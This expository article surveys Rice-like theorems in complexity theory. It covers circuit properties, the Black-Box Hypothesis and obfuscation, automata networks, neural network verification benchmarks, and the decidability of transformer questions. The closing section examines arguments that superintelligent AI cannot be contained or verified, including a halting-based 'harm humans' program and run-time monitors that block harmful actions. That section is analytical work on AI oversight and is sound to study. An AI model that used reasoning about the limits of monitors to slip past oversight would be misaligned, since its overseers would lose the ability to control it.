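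The counterpart of the halting problem for circuits is Circuit-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on some input. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan noticed that not every non-trivial semantic property of circuits is this hard to decide. For example, "outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0" is semantic and non-trivial, but it can be checked by running the circuit once.

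In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (1996), Borchert and Stephan therefore limited themselves to counting properties, which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Examples are "outputs 1 on some input" and "outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs". They proved that every non-trivial counting property is hard for a class called UP, which contains the NP problems whose yes instances each have exactly one valid proof. One problem in UP is whether a number has a prime factor below a given limit, since the proof can be the list of all its prime factors in order. A fast procedure for any non-trivial counting property would therefore make it possible to factor large numbers quickly, and RSA encryption relies on factoring being hard.

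The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. Some counts have the property and others lack it, so there is a number k such that exactly one of k and k + 1 has it. The reduction turns an instance of a UP problem into a circuit that checks a proposed proof. This circuit outputs 1 on exactly one input if the answer is yes, and on none if the answer is no. The reduction then extends the circuit so that it also outputs 1 on k extra inputs. The count is now k + 1 if the answer is yes and k if it is no, so deciding the property solves the instance.

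Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to add random conditions to a circuit so that, if any inputs make it output 1, there is a fair chance that exactly one of them still does. Their method leads to a stronger conclusion, that a fast procedure for any non-trivial counting property would solve every NP problem quickly, with a small probability of error.

Without random choices the results are weaker. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, by Hemaspaandra and Rothe, extended the hardness result from problems with one proof to problems with at most some fixed number of proofs. It also covered SPP, a class in which no instances have a known and possibly enormous number N of proofs, and yes instances have N + 1. To decide such an instance, we need a count of at least N at which the property changes. If we can quickly find large counts with the property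 and large counts without it, we can reach such a point by repeatedly halving the interval between them, and the paper proved SPP-hardness for those properties. If a property's counts are extremely far apart, the search may take too long. Rice's proof avoids this difficulty because its search has no time limit.

### Does it help to read the circuit?

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues repaired the guess in another way in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001). They conjectured that if a fast procedure can decide a semantic property by reading circuits, then a fast procedure that receives only the circuit's size and the answers to its queries can decide it too. In a query, the procedure chooses an input and observes the circuit's output. For example, one query is enough to find what a circuit outputs on the all-zero input. "Fast" means running in polynomial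 time, with random choices allowed and a probability of at least two thirds of being right on every circuit.

This conjecture is now called the Black-Box Hypothesis. Without time limits, a similar statement about confirming properties follows from the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis by November 2026, because a proof would also establish P ≠ NP. Finding out by queries alone whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1 may require trying all 2ⁿ inputs. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) explains that this problem becomes Circuit-SAT when a circuit replaces the black box. If P equalled NP, an algorithm that reads the circuit could solve Circuit-SAT in polynomial time, and the hypothesis would be false.

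The conjecture grew out of work on obfuscation, the rewriting of programs to make them unintelligible. An ideal obfuscator would turn any circuit into an equivalent one whose text helps a fast procedure no more than querying the circuit would. Such an obfuscator would prove the conjecture. We could obfuscate each circuit before testing it, and the answer would stay the same because the property is semantic.

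Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. The idea is easiest to see in a program that contains two long random passwords, a and b, and a secret:

```
G(mode, z):
    if mode is 1 and z = a:
        return b
    if mode is 2 and z is a program that quickly returns b on input (1, a):
        return the secret
    return 0
```

Anyone with the text of a program that computes the same function, however scrambled, can submit that text to the program in mode 2 and receive the secret. Someone who can only query the program has no text to submit and almost no chance of guessing a. A circuit can't take its own text as input, because its input has a fixed length, so the proof for circuits uses encryption to get the same effect. That proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way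 functions would exist too, so efficient obfuscators are impossible even without that assumption.

If one-way functions exist, this result refutes a conjecture stronger than the Black-Box Hypothesis, about procedures that have to be right only on some circuits, but it does not refute the hypothesis itself. For circuits that compute functions like G, the first bit of the secret is easy to find from the circuit but impossible to find quickly from queries. The original hypothesis concerns procedures that are right about every circuit, including circuits that differ from G on a few inputs, which seem hard to recognise. In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) still called the hypothesis "a major open problem".

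Disproving the hypothesis may be just as hard. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, studied properties that are sensitive at some function f, meaning that changing f's output on a single input often changes whether f has the property. "Never outputs 1" is as sensitive as possible at the function that always returns 0, since changing any of its 2ⁿ outputs destroys the property. Sensitive properties are hard to decide by querying the function, because the queries may miss the one changed output.

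Suppose that a fast procedure nevertheless decides such a property by reading circuits, and that f has a small circuit. We can then test whether any circuit C ever outputs 1:

1. Apply the method of Valiant and Vazirani, so that C probably outputs 1 on exactly one input if it does so on any.
2. Move that input to a random position.
3. Combine the result with the circuit for f, so that the new circuit differs from f exactly where C outputs 1.
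4. Run the procedure on the new circuit. If its answer differs from its answer for f, C outputs 1 somewhere.

If f is sensitive at a large enough share of its inputs, repeating these steps solves Circuit-SAT. For f sensitive at fewer inputs, though still exponentially many, Impagliazzo and colleagues used another technique to reduce the exponential time needed for Circuit-SAT. At the time, this would have contradicted a form of the exponential-time hypothesis, whose basic form has since been refuted. Such a speedup would still go further than OpenAI's algorithm, which works on formulas with short clauses. Rewriting a circuit as such a formula adds a variable for nearly every gate, which can cancel the savings when the circuit has many more gates than inputs.

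Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false if and only if Circuit-SAT is fairly easy. Their argument proves a statement of this kind for counting properties, using the fact that every non-trivial counting property is sensitive to at least half of the possible changes at some function with a small circuit. Chapman and Williams state the result as an equivalence: Circuit-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits if and only if polynomial-size circuits never gain an advantage in deciding a counting property by reading a circuit instead of querying it.

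A variant of the method applies to whether a given circuit has an equivalent of at most a given size, the counterpart of asking whether a program could be rewritten in under 100 lines. Take a circuit C and a circuit R for a random function, with separate inputs, and combine them so that the whole outputs 1 only when both do. If C never outputs 1, neither does the combination, so a tiny circuit can replace it. If C outputs 1 on some input, fixing that input reduces the combination to R, which almost certainly has no small equivalent, so the combination has none either. A fast procedure for deciding whether a small equivalent exists would therefore solve Circuit-SAT.

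### Where the answer is known

For some kinds of circuit and some kinds of procedure, researchers have settled whether reading beats querying:

| What we analyse | Procedure | Does reading beat querying? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits | Polynomial time, random choices | Unknown | Open |
| Only circuits for functions like G | Polynomial time, random choices | Yes | Proved if one-way functions exist |
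| Read-once branching programs | Polynomial time, random choices | Yes | Proved |
| Monotone read-once formulas | Polynomial time, random choices | No | Proved |
| All circuits | Constant-depth circuits | No | Proved |

A read-once branching program is a flowchart that tests each input bit at most once along any path. It outputs 1 on some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an exit marked 1, and a simple search of the chart finds such a path if one exists. If we can only run the program and see its output, we may need to try all 2ⁿ inputs, where n is the number of input bits.

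A monotone read-once formula uses each variable once and has no "not". About n² queries are enough to reconstruct such a formula with n variables, so seeing its text helps little.

The last row is a result of Chapman and Williams about much weaker procedures. A constant-depth circuit has a fixed number of layers, however long its input, although each gate may take any number of inputs. Unless it is enormous, such a circuit can't even determine whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. Suppose one of them decided a non-trivial semantic property of circuits. As in Rice's proof, take a circuit C that differs from the always-0 circuit in whether it has the property. For any string y, write the circuit

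Dᵧ(x) = C(x) if y has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

Only the symbols that spell out y change from one Dᵧ to the next. Inserting y there and running the supposed procedure would therefore determine whether y has an odd number of 1s, with no extra layers. This is impossible, so every semantic property that such a procedure decides holds for either all circuits with a given number of inputs or none of them. The result needs no exception for the all-zero input, since these procedures are too weak to run the circuit. It doesn't apply to ordinary program analysers, which can run the circuit.

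Most of the hardness results above are about worst cases. Ilango and Lombardi (2025) linked worst-case hardness to average-case hardness using a weaker form of obfuscation, which requires only that the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits of equal size be indistinguishable. If a strong version of this obfuscation is possible and Circuit-SAT is hard in the worst case, then it is also hard on average under a suitable distribution of instances.

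### Automata networks

The states of a program with bounded memory form a graph, with an arrow from each state to the next. Automata networks offer a general way to study such graphs. A network has n cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and each cell has a circuit that computes its next value from the current values of the cells. A short list of circuits can describe a graph with 2ⁿ states.

The slides *Bornes de complexité générales pour les systèmes dynamiques finis* (2026), from the French research project ALARICE, summarise the Rice-like theorems that Guilhem Gamard, Kévin Perrot and others have proved for these graphs since 2021. The theorems concern questions in a logic that can refer to states, sets of states and arrows, such as whether some state leads to itself or whether two different states ever lead to the same one. A question is trivial if the answer is yes for only finitely many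 of the graphs that networks can produce, or no for only finitely many. Every non-trivial question in this logic is NP-hard or coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

The proof translates any formula with s variables into a network whose graph has 2ˢ sections, one for each setting of the variables. A section is of type A if its setting makes the formula true, and of type B otherwise. The proof chooses the two types using the fact that any one question can tell apart only finitely many kinds of graph. A single section of type A fixes the answer whatever the rest of the graph looks like, while a graph with only type B sections gets the opposite answer, however many there are. The answer therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Goubault-Larrecq and Perrot (2025), in *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds*,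 showed that this translation can be done with only logarithmic working memory.

If we had the whole graph instead of the circuits, a known algorithm could answer any of these questions in time polynomial in the size of the graph. The questions are hard because the circuits describe 2ⁿ states so briefly. The exception that disproved the first guess about circuits doesn't affect this theorem, because the logic describes only the pattern of arrows and can't express questions about what follows the all-zero state.

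Some questions are much harder than NP, so a stronger theorem might be possible. *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) tests this on networks whose cells are arranged in ordered lists. Each tick updates the next cell in every list, and a full step lasts until all the lists are back at the beginning, which can take vastly more ticks than there are cells. Deciding whether such a network ever reaches one given state from another is PSPACE-hard. *Foundations of block-parallel automata networks* (2025) proves that, for every pattern, such as a loop of three states, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the network's graph of transitions between states contains that pattern.

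However, deciding whether different states always lead to different states is only coNP-complete. A full step keeps all states distinct exactly when every tick does, so one tick and two states that it merges form a short counterexample. The theorem would therefore be false with PSPACE in place of NP and coNP, unless PSPACE is far smaller than specialists believe.

### One machine or machines of every size

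Each of these questions is decidable because it concerns one machine of a given size. A question about all finite sizes at once can be undecidable. For example, given a program M, an input x and a number b, we can decide whether M halts on x using at most b bits of memory. But deciding whether such a b exists for M and x is the halting problem, because every run that halts uses finitely many bits.

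Boris Trakhtenbrot published the corresponding theorem of logic in 1950. A first-order sentence is a statement about objects and the relations between them, built with "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object", such as "every point has an arrow to some other point". For a given finite structure, such as a graph, we can check a sentence by trying all the objects. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in at least one finite structure. This holds even if the only relation is "there is an arrow from x to y".

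The proof represents a run of a Turing machine M as a table with a row for each step and a column for each tape square. A first-order sentence can express that the first row is a blank tape, that each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and that M halts in some row. Some finite table satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so a procedure for deciding whether a first-order sentence is true in some finite structure would solve the halting problem.

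If some finite structure satisfies a sentence, we can find one by checking all structures with one object, then all those with two, and so on. But no computable function of the sentence limits the size of the smallest such structure. If one did, we could stop the search at that limit and answer "no", which would give us a decision procedure that Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows cannot exist. Some people cite this theorem to argue that AI systems cannot be verified, but it doesn't rule out checking a single system of known size.

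If a first-order sentence is true in every structure, finite or infinite, a search through proofs will eventually find a proof of it. But no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures. Running such a procedure alongside a search for finite counterexamples would decide whether a sentence is true in all finite structures, and Trakhtenbrot proved that this is undecidable.

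People can still prove facts about a particular design that hold at every size. In the proof of S(5), a finite automaton describing a closed set covers tapes of every length, and CompCert's theorem covers source programs of every length.

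## Neural networks with a fixed amount of computation

A trained neural network is a single system of known size, made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A forward pass computes the network's output from an input. The number of steps depends only on the network's design and the length of the input, so every forward pass halts.

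A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one forward pass gives a score to every token that could come next. Other software generates text by running the model repeatedly, adding a token to the input after each pass. Transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, are Turing-complete when run this way, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025), but a single pass is much simpler.

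Real computers use fixed-width arithmetic, which stores every number in a set number of bits. If the input also has a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs. As with circuits, every question about how the outputs depend on the inputs is then decidable by trying every input, and Rice's theorem does not apply.

In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens, and trying them all at a billion forward passes a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Even tiny networks have too many inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard test for verification tools, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 units and five inputs, but five 32-bit numbers can take up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of values, or about 10⁴⁸. Verifiers therefore analyse whole sets of inputs at once, as static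 analysers do for ordinary programs.

### A network with two units

Take the network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where x is any number from −2 to 2, and suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5.

Interval analysis bounds each unit separately. Since x lies in [−2, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2] as the range for y, so the analysis raises an alarm. This is a false alarm like the earlier one about x − y, since the intervals don't record that both units receive the same x.

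We can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. Call a unit active if its sum is positive. Once we fix which units are active, ReLU drops out and y is a linear function of x:

| Active units | Values of x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 to 1 | x, so from 0 to 1 |
| Both | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Second only | None, since x would have to be above 1 and at most 0 | |

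The true range of y is [0, 1], which proves the property.

Most of the best tools try something cheaper before they split. They enclose each ReLU between straight lines. For x from −2 to 2, ReLU(x) is at most x/2 + 1, and ReLU(x − 1) is at least s(x − 1) for any slope s between 0 and 1. So

y ≤ x/2 + 1 − s(x − 1).

With s = 0, the right-hand side can reach 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With s = ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5, so the property holds without a split. The lines give a tighter bound than the intervals because they preserve the dependence on x. But no choice of s gives a bound below 1.5, so proving y ≤ 1.2 with these lines would require a split.

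### Why the cases multiply

Each unit that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. The real number is smaller because many combinations, like "second only" earlier, are impossible. A unit also needs no split if its sum has the same sign for every input being checked, so verifying a property is much easier over a small set of inputs than over a large one.

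The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how the network is written. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more units that can switch on and off. The same properties are harder to verify on the new network.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, whether any input within the limits gives an output within the limits. The inputs can be any real numbers, but there are only finitely many combinations of active units. A list of the active units is a short proof of a yes answer, because once the list is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and these can be solved quickly.

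To show that the problem is hard, we can translate SAT into it. Suppose a formula contains the clause "a or not b or c". Let the network have inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true, and give it the unit

ReLU(b − a − c).

This unit outputs 1 if b is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to make the clause false. Otherwise it outputs 0. We add one such unit for each clause. We also have to rule out inputs such as 0.5, so for each input x we add

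ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can be 0 only if every term is 0, so some input makes the network output 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A procedure that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore solve SAT quickly too.

The competition uses 100 networks of this general kind to check the verifiers themselves, since their designer knows in advance which formulas are satisfiable.

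### How far verification reaches

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about 140 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It optimises slopes like s above, splits when the bounds are too loose, and does both on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two developers wrote over two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry, which looks for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

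Many of the problems concern robustness, meaning that the network gives a particular image the same label after any change up to a certain size. A proof covers infinitely many altered versions of that image, but each new original image needs its own proof.

Results are slightly worse on problems outside the competition's own selection. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks, 10,000 for each of six image classifiers specially trained to make robustness provable. Of these checks, 2,994 (5%) ran out of time after 1,000 seconds, and for one network the share was 14%. The training also lowers accuracy. One of the better classifiers labelled 84% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%.

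The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters (weights and constants), while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Only 18 problems used the competition's largest network, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change. The vision transformers in one set of problems have two or three layers. Ladner and colleagues explain that the designers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify.

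The tools also make mistakes, even though a wrong result loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

Some disagreements come from rounding, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. A counterexample whose output missed by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted against another tool's proof.

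### Smooth functions

Splitting into linear cases works because ReLU consists of two straight pieces. Other networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has no straight pieces.

In exact arithmetic, verifying such a network means answering a question about real numbers, addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski proved that there is a decision procedure for statements about real numbers that use only addition and multiplication, and asked whether one still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Omri Isac and colleagues proved in 2023 that for networks with a certain set of smooth functions, the decidability of verification is equivalent to Tarski's question, which was still open when they wrote.

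This matters less in practice than it may seem. If the inputs lie in a bounded range, we can calculate the largest possible output to as many digits as we like. To check that the output never exceeds 1.5, we need only a few digits if the largest output is 1.49 or 1.51. We can go on calculating forever without finding out only if it is exactly 1.5. With fixed-width arithmetic, even this case is decidable, because the number of possible inputs is finite.

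### Transformers and inputs of any length

A transformer accepts inputs of different lengths. If we put no limit on the length, it has infinitely many possible inputs. As with LOOP programs, some questions about it can then be undecidable even though every forward pass halts.

Most research on this concerns the non-emptiness problem, the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all. Here, a transformer accepts an input if a certain number it computes at the end is above a threshold. Many verification tasks include this problem. For example, checking that a transformer accepts only texts in which an allowed value follows each key means checking whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

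The answer depends on how the transformer works and on what we assume about its arithmetic. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, every position gives a score to the positions in the input, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the lists at those positions. This step is called attention, and theorists study three versions:

- With softmax attention, which real models use, the weight of a position is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.
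- With average-hard attention, the positions with the highest score share the weight equally, and the others get none.
- With unique-hard attention, a single position with the highest score gets all the weight. If there is a tie, a fixed rule picks the first or the last.

Lin and Barcelo explain that theorists turned to the two hard versions because exponentials make softmax difficult to analyse.

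Attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens. Transformers get information about order from a position encoding, which adds numbers that depend on each token's position, or from masking, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones.

### Counting with attention

Non-emptiness is undecidable even for very simple transformers that use softmax attention without position encoding or masking. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* by a reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem.

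An input represents a possible solution to the equation *a*² = 2*b*² + 1 by containing *a* copies of the letter A and *b* copies of the letter B. The transformer should accept AAABB and any reordering of it, because *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 satisfy the equation. *N* is the length of the input, including the end marker.

1. In the first layer, all scores are equal, so attention takes a plain average. Every position learns the fractions a/N, b/N and 1/N.
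2. Between the layers, ReLU units keep the value a/N at every position that holds an A and replace it with 0 everywhere else.
3. The second layer takes the average again. Since a positions hold the value a/N, the result is a²/N². It computes b²/N² and 1/N² in the same way.
4. A final step accepts if a²/N² − 2b²/N² − 1/N² is 0.

The transformer accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. One layer is not always enough, but two are, because we can break any polynomial equation into a system of equations that multiply at most two unknowns together.

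The construction needs more precision for longer inputs because it has to distinguish 1/N² from 0. The number of bits only has to grow with the logarithm of N, but in fixed-width arithmetic 1/N² eventually rounds to 0 and the construction fails.

Decidability also depends on where the rounding takes place. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, compared two kinds of softmax transformer with masking. In the first, the numbers passed between layers have a fixed width, but the arithmetic inside attention may use more bits for longer inputs. Non-emptiness is undecidable for these transformers, again with two or more layers. In the second, attention also uses fixed-width arithmetic, and non-emptiness is decidable.

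Yang and colleagues applied this to testing. Suppose two transformers of a given size accept different sets of inputs, and we look for an input on which they differ by trying all inputs up to some length. For the first kind, the length we need grows faster than any computable function of the size, so no formula gives a length at which we can safely stop. For the second kind, a length exponential in the size is enough, and sometimes necessary. For example, one layer with p bits of precision can recognise inputs that contain at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter A. With p = 32, it accepts no input shorter than about 4.3 billion tokens.

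### Tilings and limits on length

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) had earlier used a different method, based on tiling problems, to prove undecidability for average-hard attention. A tiling problem is to decide whether square tiles from a given set can be laid so that neighbouring tiles match. Like the tables in Trakhtenbrot's proof, tilings can represent runs of a Turing machine, and the paper's version of the problem is undecidable.

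In this construction, the input lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from the position encoding, which contains each position's number and a running sum of those numbers. Attention then fetches the next tile in the same row and the tile in the same column of the next row, and ReLU units check that both match the current tile. The transformer accepts exactly the correct tilings. The construction also works if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

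If we limit the input length, the problem is decidable for any transformer, since we can try every input. It is NP-complete if we write the limit in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if we write it in binary. The same holds for deciding whether some branch of a nondeterministic program halts within n steps, depending on how we write n.

With fixed-width arithmetic, it is decidable whether a transformer accepts at least one input, even with no limit on input length. A fixed-width position encoding eventually either repeats or stays at a single value. Suppose it repeats. If the transformer accepts an extremely long input, we can cut a stretch out of the middle without changing the output, because the numbers have too few bits to represent the difference. So if the transformer accepts at least one input, it accepts one of at most exponential length, and the problem is in NEXPTIME for periodic encodings.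 Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary encodings.

### Extremely long shortest inputs

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved a stronger lower bound for unique-hard attention. Their starting point is a transformer that accepts only inputs such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

in which a binary counter goes through all its values. At each #, attention looks back to the previous # and checks that the counter has gone up by one. With n binary digits, the transformer needs only a modest number of units, but its shortest accepted input contains 2ⁿ blocks.

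The counter then restarts repeatedly, and each full count forms one row of a table with 2ⁿ columns. To check that a tile matches the one above it, attention retrieves the tile at the most recent position with the same counter value, which is the same column of the previous row. The table can therefore represent a Turing machine with 2ⁿ squares of tape. Such a machine can count through all the numbers with 2ⁿ binary digits, which takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps. For n = 10, the shortest input the transformer accepts has more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

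Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve either problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this also holds for fixed-width arithmetic.

The abstract applies the result too broadly, to "fixed-precision transformers" in general. The proof needs attention that picks out the most recent match. If every layer uses masking and picks the earliest match, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Yang and colleagues proved that with softmax attention and fixed-width arithmetic throughout, the shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long, so the doubly exponential lengths cannot occur.

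The table shows how the assumptions change the answer to whether a transformer accepts any input:

| Attention | Precision | Information about order | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Grows with input length | None | Undecidable from two layers | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Softmax | Fixed between layers, growing inside attention | Masking | Undecidable from two layers | Yang and colleagues |
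| Softmax | Fixed everywhere | Masking | Decidable | Yang and colleagues |
| Average-hard | Grows with input length | Encoding with running sums | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed everywhere | Periodic encoding | Decidable, in NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed everywhere | Any encoding | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
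| Unique-hard, first or last match | Fixed everywhere | Masking | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Any, with a limit on input length | Any | Any | In NP if the limit is in marks, in NEXPTIME if in digits | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

### Which assumptions fit a real model

A deployed language model uses fixed-width arithmetic and has a maximum input length, so none of the undecidable rows describes a single forward pass. The last row fits best. A model with room for n tokens takes at least n steps to read them, so it is reasonable to write the limit in unary, as n marks. Deciding whether some input makes the model produce a given output is then in NP, like the verification of ReLU networks, because any such input can be checked by running the model once. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works whenever no such input exists.

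Limiting input length also removes much of the difference between idealised transformers and real ones. Theorists often describe transformers with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting the tokens seen so far. Without a length limit, C-RASP can express computations that fixed-precision transformers can't perform. But *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that for inputs up to a given length, any C-RASP program can be translated in polynomial time into a restricted form that matches fixed-precision transformers.

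The hardness results describe the worst case, and their proofs use transformers designed by hand to check tilings or run counters. Training may never produce anything like them. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained models, and no theory matched all the results. Theories based on hard attention predict that transformers have trouble telling whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, but small transformers learned to do it. The theories were more often wrong when they predicted that a task is easy, because such predictions, like the hardness proofs, tend to rely on a hand-made network that training may not find.

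Verifiers may therefore do better on trained transformers than the worst case suggests, as they already do on ReLU networks. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. The method uses an existing model checker and can check, for example, whether two programs accept the same inputs. That problem is undecidable, so the method must fail on some programs. For transformers themselves, Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that formal verification remains "largely out of reach".

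## From Rice's theorem to unverifiable AI

Transformers are expensive to verify. Some authors argue that advanced AI systems face a worse obstacle, because Rice's theorem makes it impossible to verify them at any cost. The argument has three premises:

1. Safety is a non-trivial property of how a system behaves.
2. Advanced AI systems form a Turing-complete class, so every program has an equivalent among them.
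3. To be assured of safety, people need a procedure that gives the right answer about every system in the class.

By Rice's theorem, no such procedure exists. If all three premises are true, nobody can be assured that advanced AI is safe. Nobody disputes the theorem, so the disagreement is about the premises.

### Harm after a halting program

The best-known version of the argument is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose that a function Harm(R, D) decides whether running the program R on the input D will harm humans. They then write this program, in which T is any Turing machine and I is any input:

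```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm humans
```

T only writes on its tape, so running it harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would decide the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that at least one of its possible operations harms humans.

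"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence, where containment means stopping a program whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires deciding in advance whether the program will do harm. A looser form of control doesn't, because we can run HaltHarm and block the instruction "harm humans" if the program ever reaches it, without knowing whether T stops. The run-time check that keeps a program from outputting 7 works the same way. A monitor can easily recognise harm in HaltHarm because it is a single labelled instruction. An email or a protein design has no such label, so a real monitor would have to work out which actions are harmful, which is much harder.

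Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume that a judge program already exists that takes an input and an output and approves or rejects the output, and they ask whether an AI model produces only approved outputs. In their informal proof, a model runs the supposed verifier on its own text and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts, like S, the program that returned 7 whenever a decider certified that it never would. They are nevertheless optimistic, and want developers to build AI out of parts that have proofs instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

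### Safety as a property of the function

Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the traits people want in an AI are not of this kind.

A contained machine, in Fox's sense, never reveals dangerous information in its output or while it is working. For any contained machine, there is another that computes the same function but first writes a dangerous secret on its tape and erases it. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, so the second machine isn't contained. A moral machine has to act in time. Fox imagines a driverless school bus with less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that makes the right choice an hour later may compute the same function as a moral machine, but it isn't moral. Alfonseca and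 colleagues had also used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can recognise superintelligence. Fox replies that speed matters here too, since people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question.

Fox concludes that it is still an open question whether these traits are decidable. Rice's theorem does leave the question open, but the proof about HaltHarm reduces the halting problem directly to the question of harm, without using Rice's theorem. Small changes to the program extend that proof to Fox's traits. For containment, the program runs T on I in a code that cannot spell out the secret, then writes the secret on the tape, so it is contained exactly when T runs forever.

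Speed takes more care. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never acts at all, so it is too slow to be moral whether or not T stops. A version with a clock avoids this:

```
Q(y):
    let n be the length of y
    run T on I for n steps
    if T has stopped by then:
        harm humans
    otherwise:
        return a harmless answer
```

Q acts promptly on every input, and it is harmless on all of them exactly when T never stops. So if "prompt" allows more time for longer inputs, no procedure can decide which programs are both prompt and harmless. With a fixed limit, such as the bus's one second, the question is decidable. A program can read only a limited amount of its input in a second, so finitely many trials would settle the question, though far too many to carry out.

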